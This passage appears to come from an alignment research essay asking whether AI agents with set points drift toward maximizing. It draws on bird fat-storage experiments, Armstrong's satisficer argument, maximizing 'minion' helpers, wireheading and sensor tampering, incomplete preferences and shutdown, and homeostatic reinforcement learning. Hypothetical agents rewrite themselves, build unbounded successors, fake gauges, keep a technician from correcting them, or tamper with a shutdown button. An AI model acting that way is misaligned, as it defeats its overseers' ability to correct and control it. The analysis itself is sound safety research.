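However, an agent's reserve can keep growing even when its consumption is steady. Chamberlain and Wilson describe an earlier result by Schechtman about a consumer who doesn't discount the future, earns no interest and can't borrow. As the consumer's lifespan increases, consumption settles at the average income, but savings go to infinity. Few real agents are that patient and can also store their savings at no cost.

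### What birds and people store

Animals also have to decide how much to store, but unlike the consumers in these models, they face physical risks from carrying their reserves. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, modelled an animal that burns one unit of energy per period and finds food with a known probability. It always starves when its reserves reach zero, starves half the time at one unit, and never starves at two. Each additional unit of fat raises its chance of dying from something else, such as a predator, by 1 per cent. Nettle and colleagues worked backwards through 100 periods to calculate the policy that gives the best chance of survival.

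In this model, an animal that always finds food should start eating only when its reserves fall to 2 units. If it finds food 80 per cent of the time, it should start at 4 units, and at 40 per cent it should start at 7. Even when the animal fails to find food more often than not, the best reserve is only a few times the minimum, because every unit of fat adds danger. The model predicts that people and other animals store more fat when their access to food is insecure, which Nettle and colleagues call the insurance hypothesis.

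Experiments on small birds support the idea that an agent would want a larger reserve when its supply is less certain. In one experiment, captive greenfinches received the same total amount of food either freely or at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the 11 birds became significantly heavier when the timing was unpredictable. Among willow tits, low-ranking birds, which others can push away from food, carried the most fat. When researchers removed the dominant birds, the low-ranking ones lost weight. This weight loss is relevant to drift toward maximization because it shows that a reserve can shrink when the danger passes.

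In the longest of these experiments, which lasted 19 weeks, Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues (2021, *Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance*) gave some of their 69 young starlings constant access to food and deprived the others for five unpredictable hours a day, five days a week. Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, report that by the end the deprived birds were about 2.7 per cent heavier than the others, although they had eaten slightly less. Their plucked feathers also grew back more slowly, and the protective ends of their chromosomes shortened faster. The deprived birds seem to have built up their extra reserve by using less energy to repair their bodies.

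In four other starling experiments that Bateson and Pepper review, the gain was about 3 per cent. They conclude that unpredictable food changes the set point itself, so the birds defend a slightly higher weight. But zebra finches don't gain weight under such treatment, and starlings that became heavier when they lost 29 per cent of their feeding time became lighter when they lost 40 per cent. Past a certain point, the birds apparently couldn't maintain the reserve that is optimal in theory.

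Evidence from people is weaker. Nettle and colleagues combined 301 measurements from 125 papers on the link between body weight and food insecurity, which includes running out of food and worrying about it. Food-insecure people had 21 per cent higher odds of being overweight or obese. But the link was absent among men and children, and in poorer countries taken together. Among adult women in high-income countries, Bateson and Pepper put the increase in odds at about 50 per cent. More than half of the measurements came from the United States. Allowing for income and similar factors weakened the link only slightly. But no experiment has subjected people to every aspect of food insecurity, and poverty might cause both the insecurity and the weight gain in ways the studies didn't measure.

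Bateson and Pepper speculate that fat may have greater disadvantages for men than for women. In the model, increasing the disadvantage of each unit of fat makes the best reserve smaller and less responsive to risk. This doesn't explain the lack of a link in poorer countries. The bird experiments, where researchers controlled the food supply, are better evidence that a reserve grows with risk and stays within limits.

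### Regulation in advance of need

Reserves are only one way to prepare. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word *allostasis* for regulation that acts in advance of a need. In *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling calls the usual picture of homeostasis flawed. He argues that the body's goal is to keep adjusting its internal state in ways that help the animal survive and reproduce, rather than to keep that state constant. Correcting errors only after they occur is inefficient, so a well-designed system predicts its needs and prepares to meet them before they arise. The animals in the experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss did this when they learned to warm themselves before an injection of ethanol.

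The ability to predict shortages can replace a reserve, though it might also lead an agent to hoard, since it can stock up for a shortage it foresees. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, took food away from 16 starlings for five hours on half the days of a 32-day experiment. For eight of the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green for an hour before each shortage. The other eight saw the green bowl just as often, but at times that did not predict the shortages.

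The warned birds ate less while the bowl was green, though the researchers had expected them to eat more. They still lost less weight during the shortage than the unwarned birds did, and they ate less and regained less when the food came back. Parker and colleagues infer that the warned birds had learned to lower their energy use in advance, although they didn't measure energy use directly. Both groups grew heavier over the experiment, by an average of 1.43 grams or 1.88 per cent, but the unwarned birds were heavier overall once the researchers allowed for how recently each bird had gone hungry. The experiment had only eight birds in each group and found no detectable difference in how fast the two groups gained weight, so it doesn't show how far prediction can replace a reserve.

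A robot that gets a day's warning of power cuts from a weather forecast can charge fully and postpone heavy work, so it doesn't need to store a month's worth of batteries. Better foresight reduces the reserve an agent needs against the dangers it can predict. But it may also reveal more distant dangers that a short-sighted agent would not have prepared for, so greater intelligence could make the total reserve smaller or larger.

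### What limits a store

An animal can keep a much larger reserve if it doesn't have to carry it. According to *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, a review of research on tits and chickadees, a single willow tit or Siberian tit may hide 50,000 or more food items in a year. Seeds hidden in trees don't slow the bird down or make it easier to catch, as fat does, but other factors limit how much it stores.

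Theft is one risk of storing food. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* explains that animals such as bees and hamsters bring all their food to one place that they can defend, while animals that can't defend a central store hide each item separately. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, a study of red squirrels, points out that spreading the hiding places farther apart reduces theft but takes more energy. The animal also has to find its food again. The review of tits notes that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a larger memory region may leave less for other abilities. Time is limited too. *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior* reports that wild Syrian hamsters leave their burrows for only about 90 minutes a day and must use that time both to gather food and to find a mate.

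A machine would escape several of these limits. Supplies kept in a shed don't slow a robot down, a cheap database can record where everything is, and a robot with helpers can gather supplies around the clock. Other limits would remain. Stored batteries age, and if a tenth fail each year, a robot with 1,000 has to replace 100 a year to maintain its store. Large stores also need space and protection, and attract thieves. Better technology would ease most of these limits, though the calculations above suggest that this would greatly enlarge the store only where large dangers are not much rarer than small ones.

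The other difference is who is harmed by too large a reserve. A bird that carries too much fat is more likely to be caught by a hawk, so natural selection has limited how much fat birds carry. A robot that stripped the copper from a town's power lines to build spare generators would mostly harm the town. That harm would limit the robot's reserve only if its designers had made it count harm to the town among its own losses, or if the town could stop it.

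## Whether the agent would rewrite itself or build a maximizer

A penalty for excess restrains an agent only while the agent, or whatever acts for it, still has the penalty. An agent that can edit programs could delete the penalty from its own program, or write a new program without the penalty to act for it. An agent with modest needs might then become a maximizer or build one.

Armstrong gave the best-known reason to expect this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Let U be whatever the agent values, and compare a world that contains an agent maximizing U with one that contains an agent satisficing it:

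E(U | maximizer) ≥ E(U | satisficer)

The maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes picks another. So a satisficer looking for a way to reach its threshold can turn itself into a maximizer, which then chooses the remaining actions. If it already knows how to rewrite its program, that may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. Armstrong allows an exception if other agents might punish it for being a maximizer.

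The inequality shows only that a satisficer may become a maximizer. If its current plan already reaches the threshold, it has no reason to change anything.

### Sally on the game show

A reader of the post, BruceyB, devised a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would take the 9, because 9 is enough for her, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the show begins.

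Sally runs into trouble because she judges each choice separately. A satisficer that committed in advance to a complete strategy could plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. Another reader thought it would behave more like the original satisficer than Armstrong suggested, because when several strategies reach the threshold, it can still choose among them as it did before.

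A set-point agent on the same show wants exactly nine paperclips, and its loss is (x − 9)², where x is the number it takes home. If it stays as it is, it takes home 8 or 9, for an expected loss of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If it becomes a quantity maximizer, it takes home 8 or 10, for an expected loss of 1.

| Contestant | Expected result if unchanged | Expected result as a quantity maximizer | Converts? |
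|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a threshold of 9 | 8.5 clips | 9 clips | Yes |
| Capped maximizer, min(x, 9) | utility 8.5 | utility 8.5 | Indifferent |
| Set-point agent, (x − 9)² | loss 0.5 | loss 1 | No |

The set-point agent would decline in most other games too. It already makes the choices that minimize its expected loss, so a successor with a different aim can usually only match it. The exceptions are games in which other people treat the successor differently.

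Armstrong's inequality still applies to this agent, but U now stands for closeness to the set point. The agent would welcome a successor that regulates the same quantity better. Suppose a more easygoing agent also has a set point of nine but accepts any expected loss of up to 2. On its show, losing the toss brings 7 paperclips, a loss of 4. Winning brings an offer of 10, a loss of 1, which the agent can refuse and get 9 instead. The easygoing agent would accept the 10, so its expected loss is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, which is above its limit. A strict version of itself would refuse the 10 and have an expected loss of 2, which is within the limit. The easygoing agent therefore makes itself strict, for the same reason that Sally converted. Self-modification can thus push an agent toward assurance maximization even when it doesn't push the agent toward maximizing quantity.

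When a reader suggested penalizing Sally for every extra paperclip, the reply was that she would already be a maximizer, and a dangerous one. She might take over the universe first, put every possible precaution in place, and make exactly nine paperclips just before the last usable energy ran out. This plan works for an agent that is scored once, at the end. Our warehouse robot has to keep its charge near 80 per cent every day. If it spent ten days trying to take over with its battery at 60 per cent, it would add 400 to its loss each day, 4,000 in all, before it had secured anything. A homeostatic agent can still build defences, but it has to keep meeting its needs while doing so.

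### Limits outside and inside the goal

Another reader thought Armstrong's choice of agent made his conclusion too easy to reach. His satisficer values every additional paperclip but doesn't value the rule that makes it stop. The reader compared it to a man who wants only money and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. Such a man isn't honest and can be expected to suspend it. The reader preferred to put the limit inside the utility function, for instance by assigning a utility of 1 when the agent's expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would refuse to become a quantity maximizer, because doing so would take the expected number outside that range. Armstrong replied that they agreed on the facts and were arguing about the word "satisficer".

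Armstrong came back to the idea in 2017. *Agents that don't become maximisers* traces the original problem to the satisficer's test, which sets a minimum expected utility but no maximum, so the maximizer's plan passes whenever any plan does. With an upper limit, the maximizer's plan can fail because its expected utility is too high. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which has a utility function U and tries to keep its expected utility between two bounds, q and r. He thinks the idea is sensible because extreme plans tend to have unforeseen side effects. But he doesn't regard the agent as useful in itself, and he says only that it doesn't turn into a maximizer directly.

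The qualification matters because bounds on an *expected* value leave the agent free to gamble. Suppose it must keep its expected number of paperclips between 8 and 10. It could switch on a machine that has a 0.9 per cent chance of making 1,000 paperclips and otherwise makes none, because the expected number is 9, which is within the range. The set-point agent would average the losses from the two possible outcomes, get an expected loss of about 8,900, and leave the machine switched off. A robot that only had to keep its *average* motor temperature at 40 degrees could likewise accept a coin toss between 0 and 80 degrees. A set point restrains an agent from such gambles only if the penalty applies to each outcome before the agent takes the average.

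An agent with several needs might seem safer, since a successor that maximized one of them could ruin the others. A reader raised this in 2011, and Armstrong answered that several thresholds reduce to one. If the agent wants expected U₁ above N₁ and expected U₂ above N₂, it can define

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and ask for an expected U₃ above zero. It is then an ordinary satisficer, with an ordinary satisficer's reason to convert.

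His formula is stricter than the two requirements it replaces. Suppose a coin toss leaves U₁ three units above its threshold and U₂ one unit below, or the other way round. Both utilities are one unit above their thresholds on average, so the agent with two thresholds meets both requirements. But U₃ is −1 however the coin lands. The reduction can produce a new agent, but that agent won't always make the same choices as the old one.

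The reader replied differently, arguing that maximizing U₃ is much harder than maximizing a single quantity and allows fewer extreme plans. The more things an agent has to look after, the more likely it is that anything it ignores is connected to one of them. An agent that cares about a significant share of the hundreds of things people care about might find it hard to serve those well while ruining the rest. Armstrong accepted that combining the needs was sensible and objected only to building a satisficer out of the combination. The reader's reply is plausible for an AI with many human-like concerns. It offers little reassurance about a robot that cares only about its battery charge and motor temperature, since both can be perfect in a world with no people.

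### A helper without the laziness

The agent could build a maximizer without changing itself. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought the real danger was that an agent with a limited goal would build a maximizing "minion" to gather resources for it, and that the minion would keep gathering them after the agent was satisfied.

Suppose an agent cares only about having exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and avoiding effort, because it finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because that would be a lot of work for a tiny gain in safety. But it could rent a server and run a copy of its own program with the laziness removed. That takes hardly any work, and the copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance of there being 100 paperclips from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent. People do something similar when they take a stimulant because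 they can't otherwise concentrate well enough to hold down a job.

Critics of homeostatic designs make the same objection to agents with several needs. An agent with a helper no longer has to choose between its needs, because it can eat lunch while the helper builds the fortress.

Defenders of these designs concede that this could happen. They think a safe agent needs other properties besides set points. But they argue that using the helper would also lower the agent's utility. Going from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent reduces the chance of failure by about one in ten thousand. If a failure would lower the agent's utility by 1,000, the improvement is worth about 0.1, and the agent won't hire the helper if the rent, the electricity and the trouble of supervising it would lower its utility by more than that. This reply doesn't show that the loss will stay that large, and a capable agent might lose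 very little by running a copy of itself.

A second reply is that the helper should inherit all of its maker's needs and its disposition to stop once they are met. This is a recommendation to designers, but a homeostatic agent would have its own reasons to follow it. Suppose that a helper could steady our robot's charge and reduce its expected loss over the coming year from 4 to 1, but might instead seize the power supply for its own purposes and leave the battery flat, for a loss of 6,400. The robot gains only 3 if the helper works as intended, so it should refuse to build the helper unless the chance of a seizure is below about one in 2,100. The robot has the same problem with its helper that its designers have with the robot. If it can't reliably build a helper that shares its set points, it has good reason not to build a powerful one.

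The robot has no such reason to pass on its laziness. An overheated motor harms the robot whoever caused it, so a good helper wouldn't ignore the motor. But the robot dislikes only its own effort, not the helper's. A robot that hires a helper therefore tends to pass on its set points for the state of the world but not the limits on its own effort. A designer could fix this by counting every helper's work as the robot's own, but it is hard to define a helper. A copy of the robot on a rented server clearly is one, but a paid contractor, or a firm that the robot persuades to build a power station, is harder to classify. As a commenter told Armstrong's readers, a rule against unleashing or becoming a maximizer "or something similar" is very tricky to write.

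Defenders add that diminishing returns should eventually send the helper from its wall to some other need. This works for a single helper with a lot to do. If the robot can build a separate helper for each of ten needs, no helper has to stop its own task to make time for another need, and they compete only for materials, space and power. A helper that shares all ten needs would notice if its wall used up copper that another need required, but not if it used up copper that a nearby town required.

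Two further replies depend more on the agent's surroundings. The first is that the main agent would be answerable for whatever its helpers did, as a company is for its subcontractors. This gives it a reason to be careful as long as somebody can find out and impose a penalty. The second is that a customer who asks for 100 paperclips will eventually take them away, leaving the agent nothing to guard. Designers can therefore remove much of the motive for building fortresses by defining a task as a delivery, but they can't do this for keeping a battery charged, because the battery always needs recharging.

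### Moving the set point or faking the sensor

A robot whose battery is at 60 per cent, with a set point of 80, can close the gap by driving to its dock. It could also lower its set point to 60, or tamper with its gauge so that it always shows 80. Either change might take less effort than the drive, and far less than building a generator. Manipulating one's own reward signal instead of earning the reward is called wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through wires.

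Bach turned this into an argument against the paperclip scenario. He called it the "Lebowski theorem", after the lazy hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports that he proposed in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* gives the strongest version of the idea, in which an AI clever enough to kill everyone in pursuit of more paperclips would find it easier to bribe someone to change its code, make a copy of itself with an easier reward function, or aim gamma rays at its own memory until its score reached the maximum. If so, a misaligned AI would most likely end up blissful and idle.

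The usual answer is that it depends on what the agent uses to judge a plan. Suppose the robot loses five points of charge a day when it doesn't recharge. If it makes the gauge always read 80 and stays where it is, its battery will be at 40 after four days and flat after twelve. A robot that judges plans by the predicted *reading* expects a loss of zero for as long as the gauge works, so it favors the plan. If it judges plans by the predicted *charge* instead, it expects a loss of 1,600 on the fourth day and 6,400 on the twelfth, and rejects the plan even though it knows the gauge would read 80. It would also refuse to lower its set point, because it judges that change by its current set point.

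So the Lebowski theorem holds for some agents and fails for others, and a homeostatic design could be either kind. A simple thermostat responds only to its sensor, but it can't plan to tamper with it. The agents that might tamper are those that both plan and learn from an internal signal. Keramati and Gutkin's agents and MicroPsi agents both learn from such a signal. An agent that also plans could come to care about the charge, as its designers intended, or about the signal that normally goes with it. As long as it can't reach its own sensors, it behaves the same way in either case.

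A set point can change without tampering, as when the body raises its target temperature during a fever. If a robot's set points serve some deeper goal, as Sterling thinks the body's do, the robot will revise them whenever that goal requires it, so they restrain the robot only as far as the goal does. For example, a robot that charges its battery to only 80 per cent to make it last will raise that target to 100 when it gets a tougher battery. That change is harmless, but if the target exists to maximize a company's deliveries, the robot will change it whenever that would increase deliveries, which could do harm.

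An agent that tampers with its signal may not be harmless either. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a reward-seeking agent that takes over the world and neutralizes everyone who might interfere, then sets its own reward permanently to the maximum. People who might repair the signal are a threat to it. A robot with a set point has less to gain, because it can't improve on a loss of zero. It has no use for a bigger number or more memory to store it in. But it would still act to keep the loss at zero. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a technician would correct the gauge and reveal a loss of 400, the robot would accept a loss of up to 40 to keep the technician out. It would also have to stay powered, because the gauge gives no reading without power.

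A related problem arises if a satisficer must never let its expected utility fall below its threshold. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate. Here too, the requirement applies to the agent's own estimate, although its designers meant it to apply to the world.

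A robot that values its real charge will look after its power supply, and one that values the gauge reading will still look after the gauge, so the choice between the two designs is not simply between a dangerous agent and an idle one.

### Needs without a common currency

Adding up squared losses puts every need on a common scale, so the robot can trade missing charge against heat in the motor. A designer might instead build a robot that has no such scale and refuses any change that leaves either need less satisfied. Its preferences would then be incomplete. Between a cooler motor and a fuller battery, it would neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, slightly improving one would make the robot prefer it. Instead, the robot would still have no preference.

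Some people have hoped that such gaps in an agent's preferences would make it safer, especially by making it easier to shut down. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that the gaps would not last. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Their example is two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza.

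| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

The friends accept an exchange only if both of them like it. Both would exchange mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. No single utility function describes the pair's preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

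Suppose the friends are equally likely to start with a mushroom pizza and get one offer, of anchovy, or to start with an anchovy pizza and get one offer, of pepperoni. With their vetoes, they refuse both offers, so John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree beforehand to give up these two vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and John's expected utility rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. The chance of anchovy is the same as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom as the other possible outcome.

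The agreement needs adjusting when the offers aren't balanced. If the friends are twice as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, giving up both vetoes benefits only John. So David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his veto. The chance of anchovy is then the same as it was without the agreement, and each of them gains a third of a unit. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with gaps of this kind can do better by its own standards if it commits to filling them, and that doing so makes it a utility maximizer.

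The paper acknowledges weak points in the argument. The friends think ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they choose a pizza, which is odd, although a designer or a training process might do the thinking ahead for them. They also have to agree on how likely each offer is and how to divide the gains. A single robot would presumably have one set of beliefs for all its needs, so agreement about the likelihoods is easier to get in a robot than between two friends.

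The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed incomplete preferences as a route to AI that accepts shutdown, replied to *Why Not Subagents?* that its conclusion depends on this short-sighted use of the veto. An agent that looks ahead can compare whole plans, see that accepting both offers is better for John and for David than refusing both, and so not refuse both. It needs no contract to do this, and it can still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy when those are the only options. A short-sighted agent does miss out, but it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley accepts only that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted machine.

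The dispute is part of a larger one about money pumps, which are series of trades in which an agent willingly makes each trade but ends up worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that they provide a compelling argument that rationality requires complete preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that these arguments depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and that a crucial one is probably false. He also distinguishes what rationality requires from what advanced AI systems will in fact be like. What these systems will be like matters more for the question of drift.

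*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule for agents whose preferences have gaps. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and avoids any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never knowingly ends up with less than it could have had, even when it is uncertain about the future. He also argues that a long series of choices would not gradually close the gaps, a process he calls trammelling, as long as the agent knows what choices may lie ahead. If it comes across options it had never thought of, some gaps may close, but he proves for a range of such cases that others always stay open.

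One of his examples is a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off toward the water, its destination is predictable, but it didn't prefer the water and might go to the hay tomorrow. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent still picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. If that plan involves tampering with the shutdown button, the agent will tamper with it, even though another plan was equally acceptable. Petersen answered that a choice made once doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. He agreed that gaps in an agent's preferences are not enough to make it accept shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions for that.

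Petersen and Thornley seem to have shown that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences without acting foolishly. Wentworth's objection still applies to an agent that makes one plan for its whole life and never reconsiders. But the outcome matters much less for homeostatic agents than the dispute suggests. If our robot did merge its needs for charge and a cool motor into one utility function, the best possible result would still be 80 per cent charge and 40 degrees. The robot would be a maximizer only in the decision-theoretic sense, and would want no more electricity than before.

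*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post from May 2026, argues more generally that an agent nobody can exploit need not want the whole world, because its utility function can cover its own actions or a small part of its surroundings. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays at a superhuman level and never tries to hack its way out of the game.

The merger would matter if one of the needs were open-ended. If the robot is again interested in power grids, and there is no exchange rate between learning about them and keeping its battery charged, then no number of facts can make up for losing a single point of charge while each need has a veto. A merger would set an exchange rate, and a robot with enough resources might then trade charge for facts. But a contract of the kind that John and David sign has to leave each party at least as well off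 as before. When the charge is already at its set point, the need for charge gains nothing by giving up its veto. The danger is greater when the battery is chronically low. A contract could then provide a better supply of electricity in return for some freedom to let the charge slip, and both needs would be better satisfied by their own standards.

None of these arguments proves that a set point would survive a series of rewrites. The 2026 post leaves that question open, but it distinguishes constraints that chafe, like having to ask for permission, from those that feel like part of who one is, like wanting to be kind to a partner. Sally's threshold and the lazy agent's laziness chafe, and both agents get rid of them at the first opportunity. An agent that really values its set point, however, has a reason to build successors that value it too. It is difficult to tell from an AI's behaviour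 which kind of limit it has, because the two can look the same until the AI is able to remove the limit.

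## Whether learning or competition turns needs into open-ended wants

Sally and the lazy agent changed themselves on purpose. An agent can also acquire wants that nobody chose, either because learning changes what it pursues or because the people who build and buy agents keep the ones that never stop working.

### Why rewarding relief does not make an agent insatiable

The fall in drive is the only reward in homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory that Keramati and Gutkin first published in 2011 and developed in 2014. A short calculation shows why an agent that learns to maximize this reward isn't insatiable.

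Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ the drives after each step. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The agent's total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, as a loss when the agent enters that state and as a slightly discounted gain when it leaves. Collecting the terms gives

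total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, which is in the past. It can raise the total only by keeping the later drives small, which means staying close to its set points.

Suppose the warehouse robot has its charge at 60 per cent, a drive of 400 and a discount factor of 0.9. If it charges to 80 in one step, it receives a reward of 400. If it pauses at 70, it receives 300 and then 90 after discounting. The total is 390, which is 400 minus a tenth of the drive of 100 remaining at the pause. Once at 80, the robot can receive a total further reward of at most zero, which it gets by staying there. Neither greater intelligence nor a larger supply of electricity raises this maximum.

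In the original theory, the agent's internal state changed only when the agent acted, so it could reach its set point once and stay there. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the state drift by itself, like the leaking tanks of Psi theory, and shows that maximizing reward still means minimizing deviation from the set point.

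### Self-made need

All this assumes that an increase in the drive is penalized as much as an equal decrease is rewarded. When the drive rises from 0 to 5 and falls back, the rewards of −5 and +5 then cancel, except for the effect of discounting.

Now suppose only relief counts. The rise in drive earns nothing and the fall earns 5, or 4.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent does best by repeatedly making itself as needy as it can survive, since a drive of 50 would bring ten times the relief. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by giving the robot a point for every ten per cent of charge it takes on at the dock. The robot would learn to run its battery down in order to recharge it. It would want as much electricity as it could pass through the battery, and would have a reason to fit a bigger one.

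This can happen even if discomfort still counts. If each unit of discomfort counts only w times as much as a unit of relief, the round trip earns 5(γ − w), which is positive whenever w is less than γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot leaves its battery alone if w is 0.95 but drains it if w is 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would drain the battery even if w were 0.99. Designers therefore have to match the two weights more closely for more patient agents. MicroPsi's separate settings for gain and loss would need the same care.

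In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) connect homeostatic reward to reward shaping, a technique in which programmers give a learner extra reward for progress toward a goal. In both, the learner must lose as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gains by moving toward it. Otherwise, it can accumulate reward by going round in circles.

Some rewards include a bonus unrelated to need. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed amount T to the reward for each portion. With a squared drive and portions of size K, the bonus changes the value of a portion as much as raising the set point by T/(2K) would. If the robot charges in portions of 5 points and gets a bonus of 100 for each, it behaves as though its set point were 90 instead of 80, so it charges past 80 but still stops.

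There are two ways around that limit. A robot that plans ahead could drain its battery by 5 points for a loss of 25, recharge for 25 plus the bonus, and come out 87.5 ahead after discounting. The bonus might also come from something that never enters the battery. As K shrinks toward zero, T/(2K) grows without limit, so a robot that got a bonus for each spare battery it put in the shed would have no stopping point.

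### Wants that outlive the need

People value money although it satisfies no bodily need directly. Keramati and Gutkin's theory explains how such a means becomes attractive. An agent learns to find whatever reliably comes before food rewarding, such as a coin or a light that signals feeding. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a stronger claim, that a motive can persist after the need that produced it is gone, which he called functional autonomy. For example, someone who began saving because he was poor may keep saving after he becomes rich.

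Whether our robot would do the same depends on how it stores what it has learned. A robot that plans estimates how much another battery would help it now, which is very little when the shed is full. A robot that runs on habit stores only a single value for fetching a battery. Suppose it learned during a winter of power cuts that fetching one is worth 30, and that in spring each pointless trip lowers this value by a tenth. The value is below 15 after seven trips and below 1 after 33, so the robot collects a few dozen batteries too many and then stops.

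The want becomes permanent only if something prevents this unlearning. The simplest way is for learning to end. If the developers stopped training the robot at the end of the winter and sold it with its habits fixed, it would keep valuing each battery at 30 no matter how many it had.

Of the ways learning might distort a need, a faulty learning signal comes closest to producing a true maximizer. Most models of learning adjust an estimate by the difference between the actual and expected reward, so the adjustments stop once the learner knows what to expect. *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* describes a model in which a drug adds a surge of dopamine that expectation can't cancel, and the simulated agent chooses the drug too often. If every dose raised the agent's estimate of the drug's value by the same small amount, the estimate would keep rising and eventually exceed the value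 of anything else the agent could do.

People can also come to want something more without enjoying it more. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) restate their theory that repeated drug use makes certain dopamine circuits over-reactive in vulnerable people, so that cues such as the sight of a syringe trigger increasingly strong wanting while the pleasure stays the same or declines. The change can last for years after a person stops using the drug.

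The theory is controversial for opioids. Two brain-imaging studies found no dopamine release when long-term heroin users received an opioid. Robinson and Berridge answer that the volunteers had taken methadone only a day earlier and that such scans are insensitive. In another study, morphine changed the scan reading by only 8 or 9 per cent, which they think may reflect a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine.

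If Robinson and Berridge are right, a want can grow even when the need it once served does not. But the want is for one particular thing, and cues trigger it. They also stress that many drug users never develop it. An agent with the same fault might pursue one kind of resource compulsively and everything else in moderation.

### When the set point moves

George Koob and Michel Le Moal explain addiction differently. They argue that the brain still regulates its state, but repeated drug use shifts the set point, so the user needs the drug to feel normal.

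The main evidence comes from rats that press a lever for infusions of cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day took a low, stable amount. Rats with six hours took more from day to day, until their intake was three times that of the one-hour group. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes a version of this experiment in which researchers also measured how strong a current to the brain had to be before the rats found it rewarding. This threshold rose in the six-hour rats and stayed level in the others. It rose before their cocaine intake did, and the two were highly correlated. *The dark side of emotion* reports similar results for methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine.

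*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models this idea. Each infusion quickly raises an internal variable, probably connected with dopamine, toward its set point, and slightly raises the set point too. Time without the drug lowers the set point again. It recovers fully in the 23 hours after a one-hour session, but 18 hours is not enough after a six-hour session, so the set point climbs from day to day. The rats then need more cocaine, partly because the body clears the drug faster at higher levels.

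Keramati and colleagues tested two of the model's predictions. The first was that rats with a higher set point should start pressing at a smaller dose and reach a higher maximum rate, and data from 17 rats showed that relationship. The second was that rats should press rapidly after a sudden cut in dose if they keep their drug level around a set point. Such a rat waits until its level is well below the set point before pressing, so a smaller dose than it expected leaves it with a shortfall to make up. A rat that only keeps its level above a minimum has no such shortfall. When the researchers cut the dose from 1 milligram to 0.125 milligrams in the middle of a session with 21 rats, the first two gaps between infusions were significantly shorter than the later ones. This supports the claim that the rats regulate their intake, but it doesn't test whether their set point had moved.

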